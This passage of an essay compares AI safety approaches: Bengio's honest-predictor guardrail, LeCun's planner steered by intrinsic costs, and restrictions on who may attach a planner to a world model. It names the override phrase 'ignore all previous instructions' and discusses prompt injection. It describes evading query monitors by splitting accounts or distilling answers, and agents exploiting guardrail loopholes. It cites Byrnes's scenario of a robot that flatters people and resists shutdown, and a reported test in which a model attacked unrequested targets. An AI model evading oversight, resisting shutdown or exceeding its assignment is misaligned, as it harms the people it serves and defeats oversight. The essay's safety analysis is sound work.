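Hedging helps with ambiguous descriptions but not with omissions. If the designers of the water plant's controller specify only the event "unsafe water reaches households", a plan that keeps the water safe by dumping chlorine into the river passes the check, no matter how accurate the Predictor is.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think they need one, because in their design H affects only the check and the analysis. This is reasonable for a system that answers questions, since its training never rewards it for finding gaps in H. The argument is weaker for an agent, which searches for ways to reach its goal and may well discover that H gives little weight to the river.

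### When withholding is not safe

The check is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice because nothing happens afterwards. That assumption fits the toxin question, but not a doctor's question about the antidote dose for a poisoned patient.

The formula covers part of this problem. If H is the patient's death and silence makes death more likely, the added risk of answering is negative, so the check allows the answer. But if the designers named only deliberate poisoning, the check would leave out the patient's death and might block the answer because it reveals something about the poison. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence carries risk.

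The problem gets worse when the system acts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a guardrail for a self-driving car that checks whether steering left will avoid a collision with a child crossing the road. If the guardrail rejects steering left, the car still needs another action to take. Similarly, the water plant has to run some cycle tonight, so rejecting plan B is useful only if the controller has another plan. Bengio and colleagues say that an acting system needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on when the proposed action looks riskier. At the plant, that could be plan A, with its full disinfection cycle.

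A good default depends on the situation, though. Braking is usually safe for a car, but not always in the fast lane. So the designers have to plan for refusals as carefully as for actions, and the default may need a check too.

### Fact mode

Besides checking answers, the deployment layer can limit what users may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions may be enough for a safe public interface:

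- Users may query the system only in "fact mode", the form that contextualization reserves for known information. They can ask whether X is true but not what someone would say about X.
- Users may not ask about the behaviour of agents. The example is a question about what an expert chemist would "factually" do in the user's position to synthesise LSD.

Fact mode stops users from treating the Predictor as a language model, but this isn't sufficient. The chemist question is phrased as a factual question, yet it still gets a plan out of a model of an expert. Another instance of Scientist AI would filter out such questions, along with any whose answers are likely to cause significant harm.

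Taken literally, the ban on questions about agents rules out forecasts of elections, strikes and bank runs, which many people would want from an honest predictor. The scaffold itself cannot follow the ban, because estimating the harm from a toxin recipe means predicting what the user will do with it.

The restrictions also don't prevent someone from using an outside planner. "If valve 3 stays open for ten minutes, unsafe water will reach households" is a factual statement and mentions no agent. The stranger from the water-plant example could submit thousands of statements like it and use his own planner to pick the most harmful setting. Protection then depends on the harm filter and on the restricted access that Fornasiere and colleagues also want. The filter would have to recognise the pattern across queries as well as judge each one.

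Ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, may work less well on this design. LawZero expects an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" to count only as a record that somebody wrote those words, though it says this needs more study. This protects against commands hidden in text, but not against a query that an attacker has chosen because the Predictor answers it wrongly.

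### What the safety theorem excludes

The safety bound covers harm from goals that arise inside the Predictor during training. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm, most of which the deployment layer has to deal with:

- Deliberate misuse, in which people use an honest Predictor to do harm. The toxin question seems to belong here, so the theorem gives no figure for how often the check would catch it.
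- Honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. If nobody has ever recorded the resistant organism in the town's water, the Predictor may underestimate the danger without any hidden goal.
- Adversarial queries, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system processes.
- Agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor.

The Scientist AI design also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. Two services might each stay within their limit on total risk while the combined risk of their answers exceeds it.

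These exclusions are reasonable for a theorem about one component, but they cover much of what could go wrong at the water plant, including the stranger with his own cost function. When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio about loss of control, he acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could have presented Scientist AI better. He had emphasised predictors without goals, while companies and their customers want agents. He now describes the guardrail as a first step and a Scientist AI agent as the next one. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, the new claim is that the same honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees".

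In the short term, the Predictor would check the actions of other companies' agents. Of the two kinds of monitor in use today, Bengio thinks a small classifier may be too weak to catch a capable agent, and a full-size language model may be as untrustworthy as the agent it monitors. An honest Predictor built by a different method would at least be an independent check, and he thinks it would need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

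The guardrail is also hardest to rely on when the agent it checks was trained separately. Bengio says any guardrail is imperfect and that such an agent could find its loopholes, especially if it learns from past rejections. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He still wants companies to add the guardrail, because it would reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers time to build a safer agent.

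The agent would work much like the loop around the Predictor described at the start. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to choose what to do. Wiblin pointed out that people used to criticise the plan because an oracle could easily become an agent in this way. Bengio agreed that this was roughly what he had in mind, but said the agent would keep the safety properties of the original model.

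The agent would still need a guardrail, as an example with invented numbers for the water plant shows. Suppose the user wants to stay within tonight's budget. Plan A has a 20% chance of doing so and a 99.9% chance of being safe. Plan B has a 90% chance of staying within budget and a 95% chance of being safe. If budget and safety are independent, plan A has about a 20% chance of achieving both and plan B about 86%, so the agent prefers plan B despite its 5% risk of unsafe water. A separate check that allows at most a 1% risk of unsafe water rejects plan B, and the controller uses plan A instead.

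Bengio's main worry about such an agent is that it will over-optimise. If its policy, the part that proposes actions, is much smarter than the guardrail, it may find actions that are harmful but that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. He has two remedies:

- The Predictor would give a confidence interval with each estimate, and the system would reject actions whose risk it cannot estimate reliably.
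- Developers would train the policy and the guardrail together as one neural network that answers different kinds of question. They could then keep the policy from optimising in places where the guardrail is uncertain.

The network would learn which actions achieve which goals from records of what people and other agents did and what happened next. It would not need reinforcement learning on its own actions. The agent could run experiments with gaining new information as its user goal and avoiding harm as its safety goal. Bengio also proposes this in response to the complaint that a pure predictor learns too slowly.

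He expects a guarantee of the same form as the Predictor's. The agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a goal that is both harmful and challenging. A goal is "challenging" if a randomly initialised network could achieve it only by extraordinary luck.

The argument may not carry over to an agent that searches through thousands of actions. Part of the case for the Predictor is that harmful errors would have to line up across many queries by chance, but the agent's search can find whatever errors exist. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 possible plans for the plant are unsafe and that the check wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000. A plan picked at random has only a 0.05% chance of being unsafe and passing. But about five unsafe plans would pass, and if the unsafe plans are much cheaper than the safe ones, the cheapest plan that passes is probably one of those five.

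The result on epistemic caution has a similar gap. Under that result, confident errors become rare among the queries that come up in use, but an agent's search changes which queries come up. Rejecting uncertain estimates doesn't help when the Predictor is confident and wrong. Bengio says the mathematics does not formally need the uncertainty estimates, so the guarantee would have to come from how developers train the combined network.

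Bengio and colleagues do not supply that part of the argument in their July 2026 paper, published three months after the interview. They treat the design of a Scientist AI agent as out of scope and list safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. They also warn that training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback about the results, would bring back the pressure that consequence invariance is meant to remove. The published theorem therefore supports the Predictor behind its guardrail, but the case for the agent relies on Bengio's description of how similar mathematics would apply.

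Wiblin mentions unnamed critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice. They also argue that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Cost is a particular problem for the agent because Bengio thinks it would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

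Bengio proposes starting with imperfect versions and strengthening the guarantees if time allows. LawZero could train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, or fine-tune larger existing ones, and measure whether they become more honest without losing ability. This has already been hard to measure, because most of the open-weight models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

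Wiblin also put to Bengio an argument made by many safety researchers who work on today's models. If the current course carries a 50% chance of disaster and simple fixes could cut that to 10%, the fixes are worth four times as much as a better method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should pursue both and that developing his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. But the versions of his approach most likely to arrive in time are fine-tuned from existing models, and he says fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee. Anyone deciding whether to rely on them would have to judge them by their test results.

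## The case for the planner: safety through costs and constraints

Bengio's group starts with a predictor and may add a planner later. LeCun wants a machine that acts and whose safety comes from the costs it minimises when it plans. LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he calls a position paper. It explains how the machine's parts would fit together but doesn't describe a working machine.

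LeCun points out in the paper that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems fall short of human reliability even after millions of practice runs in simulation. His explanation is that the teenager already has a world model. Someone who understands how heavy objects move knows that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, whereas a system that learns from rewards may have to take the bend too fast thousands of times to learn this. This matters for safety because a machine that can try a dangerous action in its model doesn't have to try it on the road.

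### The modules

LeCun's machine has these main parts:

- Perception takes signals from sensors and estimates the present state of the world.
- The world model makes the predictions and also fills in what perception missed.
- The intrinsic cost gives each state a number for how bad it is. The designers write it in advance and no amount of learning changes it. LeCun compares it to pain and hunger.
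- The critic is a second cost module, which learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and revises them.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

A short-term memory stores past states with their costs. The critic trains on these records by taking a past state, predicting the intrinsic cost at a later time, and adjusting itself to reduce the error. At the water plant, the intrinsic cost would be high when unsafe water reaches a house. The critic might learn that low chlorine at midnight usually means a high cost by morning. The planner could then predict only as far as midnight and use the critic's estimate for what follows, which saves a lot of computing.

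The total cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is a fixed term of the intrinsic cost, and each TC is a learned term of the critic. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so the machine can concentrate on different subgoals at different times.

### One planning cycle

A cycle runs as follows:

1. Perception estimates the present state, s[0].
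2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one step at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and the world model predicts again, until the total stops falling.
6. The actor carries out only the first action or the first few. Then perception takes another look at the world and the cycle starts again.

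LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which would let the system calculate how a slight change to each action would affect the total cost. The actor can then adjust the whole plan at once to lower that cost, instead of trying plans at random.

For example, suppose the water plant's controller can set the disinfection cycle to any length between 8 hours (plan B) and 10 hours (plan A). Each hour adds 10 to the cost. The risk of unsafe water falls smoothly from 5% to 0.1% as the cycle lengthens, and the intrinsic cost of unsafe water is still 1,000. All these numbers are invented.

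| Length of cycle | Running cost | Risk of unsafe water | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (plan B) | 80 | 5% | 130 |
| 9 hours | 90 | 0.7% | 97.1 |
| 9 hours 10 minutes | 91.7 | 0.5% | 96.8 |
| 10 hours (plan A) | 100 | 0.1% | 101 |

If the actor starts from plan B, it keeps lengthening the cycle, which lowers the total cost, until the cycle reaches about 9 hours and 10 minutes. Beyond that, each extra minute adds more to the total than it saves by reducing risk. When the planner had only two plans to choose from, it picked plan A. Now that it can search between them, it settles on a plan with five times plan A's risk. This is the correct result given that the designers set the cost of unsafe water at 1,000, because the plan has the lowest total cost at that setting.

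For simplicity, the 2022 paper describes the cycle with a single predicted future. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun notes that a world model may have to predict several futures, because the world may not be completely deterministic. The table therefore gives expected costs.

Planning like this is slow, and the machine has only one world model, so it can plan only one task at a time. LeCun therefore gives it a second way of acting, a policy module that goes straight from the present state to an action, like a driver who brakes out of habit. The machine trains this module to copy plans it has already made. When the module chooses an action, the machine uses neither the world model nor the cost.

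### Why LeCun considers the design steerable

When the machine plans, it can choose an action only by searching for one with a low total cost, so its designers can change what it does by changing the cost. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun believes that built-in guardrails will make such systems safe by construction.

LeCun also thinks that writing an objective is easier than programming each behaviour, and less likely to fail when conditions change. If a valve jams at the water plant, a script that opens the valve fails, but a planner can look for another way to get safe water to the town.

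A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun objects that it doesn't search for an answer that meets an objective. In his 2024 slides, he calls such models uncontrollable, arguing that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500.

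The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to recover from. A model that corrects its own mistakes violates the last assumption. Language models have also become good at some of what the slides ruled out, including mathematics and tool use.

LeCun's argument about fine-tuning seems stronger to me than the formula, and it doesn't depend on it.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) points out that companies fine-tune their models on common questions, but people can ask an endless variety of uncommon ones, and a model that seemed smart can suddenly answer those with nonsense. Safety training plausibly has the same limit. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand dangerous requests may still comply with a new one. A planner doesn't need earlier examples of a case, because it predicts what the particular plan would do and scores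 the prediction. But this only helps if the predictions and scores are reliable in unfamiliar cases.

The contrast with language models has also become less sharp. LeCun acknowledges in the same conversation that some systems have a language model generate many candidate answers and a second network pick the best. He considers this a very primitive kind of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. But they score their options, so a developer could add a guardrail to the score.

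A bigger gap in the argument is that LeCun's machine minimises its objectives when it plans, but not when it acts from habit. Its habits come from a policy module that has learned to copy good plans, so it may behave well in situations like those it practised and badly in others. LeCun makes the same complaint about fine-tuning. A designer could have the world model and the cost module check every habitual action first, but the machine would then lose much of the speed that habits provide.

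### Penalties and hard constraints

The penalty at the water plant puts a price on harm, so a large enough saving on the task can outweigh it. With a hard constraint, the planner instead minimises

task cost, subject to harm ≤ a fixed limit

and no saving can justify going over the limit.

At the plant, the penalty of 1,000 led to a risk of 0.5%. If the designers replace it with a constraint that risk be at most 1%, the planner shortens the cycle to about 8 hours and 50 minutes and runs at the limit, because it gains nothing from being safer than the rule requires. A limit of 0.1% forces it back to plan A. No plan meets a limit of zero, since every cycle carries some risk. So a constraint isn't automatically safer than a penalty, and designers may well want both, so that the penalty keeps the planner away from the limit.

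LeCun's descriptions of his guardrails leave unclear whether they are constraints or costs. He has written that actions should be "subject to guardrails", which is how an engineer would describe a constraint. But Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts breaking a hard-coded behavioural constraint as one of the intrinsic costs, and the 2022 paper treats every cost as a penalty in a weighted sum.

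The difference matters because the configurator can't rewrite the terms of the intrinsic cost but does set their weights, and a term for human suffering has no effect if its weight is zero. Lowering the weight has the same effect as setting the penalty too low, which earlier led the plant's planner to choose plan B. The obvious fix is to prevent the configurator from changing the weights of the safety terms. LeCun may intend this, since his 2024 slides call guardrails "immutable objective terms", but their weights would have to be immutable too.

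In the slides, guardrails also apply at every level of a plan. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the upper level plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, while a lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Because guardrails apply at both levels, the lower-level plan must also avoid harming people, such as by knocking someone over on the way to the taxi, even if the overall itinerary is sensible.

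Hard limits can make the search more difficult because they can make the cost jump, and the method of small adjustments works best when costs change smoothly. LeCun allows for other methods in such cases, including tree search. These are most practical when the machine can divide its options into a manageable number of separate choices.

### The guardrails LeCun has named

The 2022 paper suggests several safety-related terms for a robot's intrinsic cost. The cost could be low when people nearby are happy and high when they are in pain, which LeCun likens to empathy in social animals. It could also be high when the robot is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool.

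LeCun gave a longer list in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. In a LinkedIn post quoted in midian182's TechSpot article *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own proposal. He wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans.

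LeCun would add many simpler rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports two of them: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm when people are nearby, especially if you're holding a kitchen knife. He compares all these guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

LeCun and Hinton agree about empathy, but LeCun lists subservience as a guardrail, whereas Hinton, according to The Decoder, argues that any attempt to keep machines permanently subservient will fail. TelecomLive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) therefore overstates their agreement when it reports that LeCun fully agreed with Hinton.

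Engineers have a fair idea of how to write the kitchen-knife rule. The robot has to detect people, measure how far away they are and recognise what it is holding. Submission is much harder to define, starting with whom the machine should submit to. The stranger at the water plant is a human too, and a planner that submits to him will poison the town unless its empathy outweighs its submission. If empathy always outweighs submission, the machine may overrule its operator whenever it predicts that obeying would upset somebody. Deciding how to rank these two guardrails is at least as important as including them.

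LeCun has since become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models (Brown University, 2026). In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he says that people will remain the boss of their AI systems, even those that are better at research than they are. He compares this to a professor directing PhD students, and argues that people will keep the role because they use these tools for their own benefit. That is a good reason for people to want to stay in charge, but it doesn't explain what would stop a capable planner from getting around them. He and Manyika don't discuss guardrails in the conversation, which is mostly about science.

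LeCun thinks that a machine unsure of what an action will do should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, much as babies drop toys from a high chair to see them fall. Bengio's proposed agent would instead reject an action if it couldn't estimate the risk reliably. At the water plant, a planner that learned LeCun's way would have a reason to try a shorter cycle just to see what happens, so its guardrails would have to cover its experiments as well as its ordinary work.

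### Turbojets and emergency brakes

LeCun expects engineers to work out the details of safety as they build the machines. Taylor (2023) in *Fortune* quotes his comparison with someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. LeCun has also said that regulation, as well as careful engineering, helps make flying safe.

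Designing safety features for a machine that doesn't exist is difficult. But aircraft engineers could run an engine until it broke, find the faulty part and change the design, and the engine, unlike a planner, didn't search for ways around the change.

LeCun can also point to automatic emergency brakes, a success in his own field, which use convolutional neural networks to recognise what is ahead. He told Manyika that they have reduced frontal collisions by 40%. If that figure is right, they already prevent a great deal of serious harm. But an emergency brake works more like a guardrail check than a guardrail objective, because it brakes when a crash is close and doesn't search through possible routes or weigh the risk of a crash against arriving late.

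A proper test of a guardrail objective would give a planner a strong incentive to cause serious harm and measure how often the objective prevented it, including in situations the designers hadn't foreseen. LeCun's case is based on the architecture, not on results from such a test. He proposes the fixed costs in the 2022 paper, and the guardrail diagrams in the 2024 slides show where they would go.

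### Byrnes's objection

All of this depends on what the designers write into the intrinsic cost, and Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody yet knows what to write. Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such AI would work. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts that the design might lead to kind and controllable machines, but thinks LeCun's few suggestions for the intrinsic cost would more likely produce a machine that tries to escape human control.

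Some of the suggested drives directly undermine control. A robot that avoids "hunger" will try to keep its battery charged. If it works out that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to flatter them and an even stronger reason to get its own charger. Avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity lead to similar behaviour. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources, keep running and stop others from changing its goals.

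Removing those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to seek power. Byrnes doesn't think treating the machine well would be enough either. A sociopath also feels hunger and pain, and may repay kindness only while that is useful. The machine would need to value people's welfare for its own sake.

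LeCun proposes an empathy term but doesn't specify how a machine would measure joy or pain in the people around it. Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, in their company or receiving praise, and on whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. Developers would combine the ratings, with pain counting against the total, and train a network to predict the combined score. They would then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

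Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and they are delirious and thank it constantly. The robot has company, praise and joyful people around it, and nobody is in pain, so the frozen network might give this situation a perfect score. Byrnes argues that the design gives no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't choose this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would, and he notes that he isn't trying to get heroin himself.

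The underlying problem is generalisation. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike anything the machine has done. Because the planner searches for low costs, it will tend to find cases where either network wrongly gives a low one. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot discovers that films of happy people lower its cost, starts editing its own, and finds a strange visual texture that lowers the cost even further. The robot might then resist anyone who tried to switch the film off, because that would raise its cost.

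LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to keep the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour, but immutability also preserves any mistakes in the cost. Hand-written rules have the same weakness. A ban on swinging an arm near people could stop a robot from catching a child who is about to fall down the stairs. Another possible fix is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to severely limit the machine's ability to learn and invent.

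LeCun's general answer to worries about safety is the turbojet comparison. Byrnes anticipates a similar defence of the paper, that it is an early sketch and so its intrinsic cost is naturally undeveloped. He replies by imagining a proposal to bioengineer a new intelligent species that gives only a few sentences to whether the species would care about people. He would want all other work to stop until somebody had settled that question. The same problem in AI may have no solution, or may take much longer to solve than the rest of the design, in which case instructions for building dangerous AI could be public before anyone knows how to make it safe.

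Byrnes accepts that kind humans are evidence that a suitable intrinsic cost exists, although it might only work in a human body that grows up among other people. He also thinks researchers know enough to start looking for it now. He has the stronger argument here, because LeCun's paper specifies what the intrinsic cost takes as input and how the planner uses it. Researchers could test candidate costs in simulation long before anyone builds the full machine.

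### What the intrinsic cost reads

A commenter on the post objected that Byrnes had got a detail wrong, because the intrinsic cost reads the machine's internal variables, not raw video. LeCun's paper supports the commenter, describing the input as the state of the world that perception estimates or the world model predicts. This could make the cost more reliable, since a variable that tracks whether someone is in pain, whatever the lighting or camera angle, would be easier to score than pixels.

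Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first generalisation problem, but he didn't see why it would go away. It could also make labelling much harder, because the internal variables partly reflect how the machine is thinking about a scene. For example, if someone feels physically well but is in great distress, the right label depends on which of these the machine is attending to, and people would have to interpret its variables to find out.

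Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost could read variables that keep changing as the world model learns. Suppose the water plant's designers write a cost term that reads variable 412, which rises with the amount of bacteria in the water. After another year of learning, the model represents bacteria differently and variable 412 tracks the water temperature, so the fixed term penalises warm water. The designers could freeze perception and the world model, but then the machine would stop learning about the world. If they instead update the cost to keep up, it is no longer immutable, and they have to protect whatever process updates it. Byrnes's post collects everything specific the paper says about the intrinsic cost, and none of it resolves this difficulty.

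The comments offer two partial solutions. One is to train separate networks to translate the internal states into readable text. The other is to treat immutability as a matter of degree, so that people change the cost slowly and carefully and the world model changes slowly enough for them to keep up. The commenter suggested that the model's higher levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time, which would severely restrict a machine whose main attraction is how well it learns.

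The internal variables may also leave out something that a guardrail needs. LeCun wants the world model to discard details that it can't predict, just as the gas laws leave out the motion of individual molecules. The configurator also directs perception towards whatever matters for the task. If the plant's model represents only what it needs to disinfect water cheaply, it may have no variable for the fish in the river. A guardrail meant to protect the river would then have no input to work from, however heavily the designers weighted it.

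Byrnes does see an advantage in separate modules. Developers would know which part is the world model, which is the critic, and how each one learns, so they could intervene in more ways. A commenter warned against trusting these labels too much, since the actor and the critic will probably develop some world knowledge and planning ability. But if researchers learned to interpret a trained critic well enough, they could compare what it favours with what the designers intended, without first needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

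## The case for access control: deciding who may attach a planner

Neither an honest Predictor nor a well-designed intrinsic cost would stop the stranger at the water plant, who could use the accurate predictions and leave out the guardrails. So even if Bengio and LeCun both succeed, someone has to either decide who may combine a capable model with a planner or accept that anyone may.

LawZero accepts that access to Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated. Fornasiere and colleagues do expect a safe public interface to be more feasible for Scientist AI than for the leading models of 2026. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "technical safety is not sufficient".

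Deciding who may attach a planner is more pressing for world models of physical processes. In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) argues that the hard part of attacking an industrial control system is understanding it well enough to cause a particular physical effect, rather than breaking in. Gaining that understanding has sometimes taken a state years of work. A model trained on industrial process data could supply some of it, though the attacker would still need to study the specific target.

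### What it took to make V-JEPA 2 plan

Restricting planners matters more if they are easy to add, and a robot experiment at Meta gives a rough idea of the effort involved. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. The model's encoder, which has about a billion parameters, turns a frame into a long list of numbers that summarises the scene. During training, the team hid parts of each video and had the model predict the summary of what was missing. The finished model could fill in gaps in a video, but it could not predict what a robot's next movement would change.

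The team added that ability by freezing the encoder and training a new 300-million-parameter network on top of it. This network takes the summary of the present scene, the position of a robot arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the summary of the next scene. The team trained it on video from Droid, a collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control, and used just under 62 hours after discarding the shortest clips. They call this video unlabelled because they ignored what each operator was trying to do and whether it worked. But they did use the recorded arm positions, so ordinary video would not have been enough.

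The 62 hours of robot data went into completing the world model. The planner itself was a search procedure that needed no training. A person gives it a photograph of the desired result, and it scores each candidate movement by

cost = the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted summary and the goal photograph's summary

In the team's timed tests, the planner tried 800 movements, used the best of them to choose where to sample the next 800, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm then made the best movement and the planner started again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan on one consumer graphics card.

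The team ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data, and collected no new training data there. The table gives average success rates for the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. The comparison, Octo, is a robot model that imitates demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
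| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could easily differ from it by 20 percentage points. People also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks, and the planner moved from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model's errors also build up when it predicts further ahead. These results are evidence that a simple planner takes little work to add, but they don't show how much work it would take to add one that could run a long and dangerous operation.

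The cost function had no guardrail objective, even though LeCun was on the team. The planner limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model's training data contained few larger ones, but otherwise it optimised only for matching the photograph. That is reasonable for moving cups around a laboratory, but anyone who reused the planner near people would have to add safety terms.

The same paper includes an example of attaching a planner to somebody else's model. Nvidia had published the weights of Cosmos, a model that generates video, and had mentioned planning as a future use. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos on the Droid data and added the same kind of planner, in what they believed was the first reported attempt to control a robot with it. The arm reached its target in 80% of trials but never grasped the cup, and each movement took four minutes to plan. These problems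 came from the model's speed and accuracy, not from any difficulty in obtaining it or connecting a planner to it.

Later work can reuse the same encoder. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and enlarges the part that predicts the effects of actions to billions of parameters, using data from several types of robot. This costs far more than the 2025 experiment, but RoboJEPA's developers didn't have to repeat the training on the million hours of video.

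### Query-only access

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users send only queries. Users then cannot alter the model or delete its guardrail check, but they can still run a planner on their own computers and query the model about every option.

In the robot experiment, the planner evaluates 8,000 candidate movements before each of the 18 steps in a pick-and-place task. If each prediction required a separate query, the task would need 144,000 queries. A hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day would extend planning from about five minutes to nearly five months. However, robot arms need many queries because they can move in so many slightly different ways. A planner that chooses between 100 settings for a chlorine pump needs only 100 queries.

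The service can't easily judge queries by their content because the cost function stays on the user's computer. Suppose the town's engineer and the stranger both ask for the risk of unsafe water at each of the 100 settings. The service receives the same queries from both, even though the engineer wants the setting with the lowest risk and the stranger wants the one with the highest.

A search in several rounds reveals more, because each round samples near the best results of the last one. The engineer's questions would drift towards safe settings and the stranger's towards dangerous ones, so a monitor that followed the whole sequence might tell them apart. The stranger could avoid this by asking about a fixed list of settings, which takes more queries, or by splitting his questions between accounts. He could also save the answers and train a small model on them, after which he would no longer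 need the service.

Monitoring should work best for a model like the Predictor, which takes questions in ordinary language. Tran points out that V-JEPA models work with abstract mathematical representations, which mean little to a person until someone connects them to a task. A service that hosted such a model would have logs full of numbers, so it would have to work out what kind of machine the customer was controlling before it could judge whether a query was dangerous.

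### Verified users and tiers

Checking users' identities makes it harder to spread a search over many accounts. It also helps the developer interpret queries, because a request to find a security flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

OpenAI has taken this approach with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax some of the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

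Astra can already act as an agent, so OpenAI is deciding who may use one dangerous skill rather than who may attach a planner to a passive predictor. Many other customers can build products on the rest of the model. Restricting only that skill seems a better compromise than giving everyone the same access, which would either deprive defenders of a useful tool or give it to attackers as well.

Tiers don't protect against an approved user who turns malicious or loses control of his account, and they don't make the system safe when an honest user runs it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment.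 Checking the testers' identities would not have prevented any of those attacks.

Who gets approved matters too. A large security company can probably prove that it needs the full cyber functions, but the people who run a small town's water plant may not have the time or staff to apply. They would then be worse equipped than an attacker who found an equally capable model with open weights.

### Withheld weights

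Rate limits and identity checks only work if the developer keeps the weights private. Once someone has a copy, they can remove the guardrail check and query the model as often as their hardware allows. The developer also cannot recall copies if it later finds a problem.

But withholding the weights would not necessarily have prevented the V-JEPA 2 experiment. The team never changed the encoder's parameters, so they needed only its outputs. If a company kept such an encoder on its servers and sold those outputs, a customer could send in the 62 hours of robot video, about 900,000 frames at the rate the team used, and train an action predictor on what the encoder returned.

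His planner would then run at home. For a pick-and-place task, it would need only one new summary for each of the 18 steps and three more for the goal photographs. That is 21 requests instead of 144,000, so a rate limit would hardly slow it down. A developer who wants to control who can attach a planner therefore has to restrict access to the model's internal representations as well as its weights.

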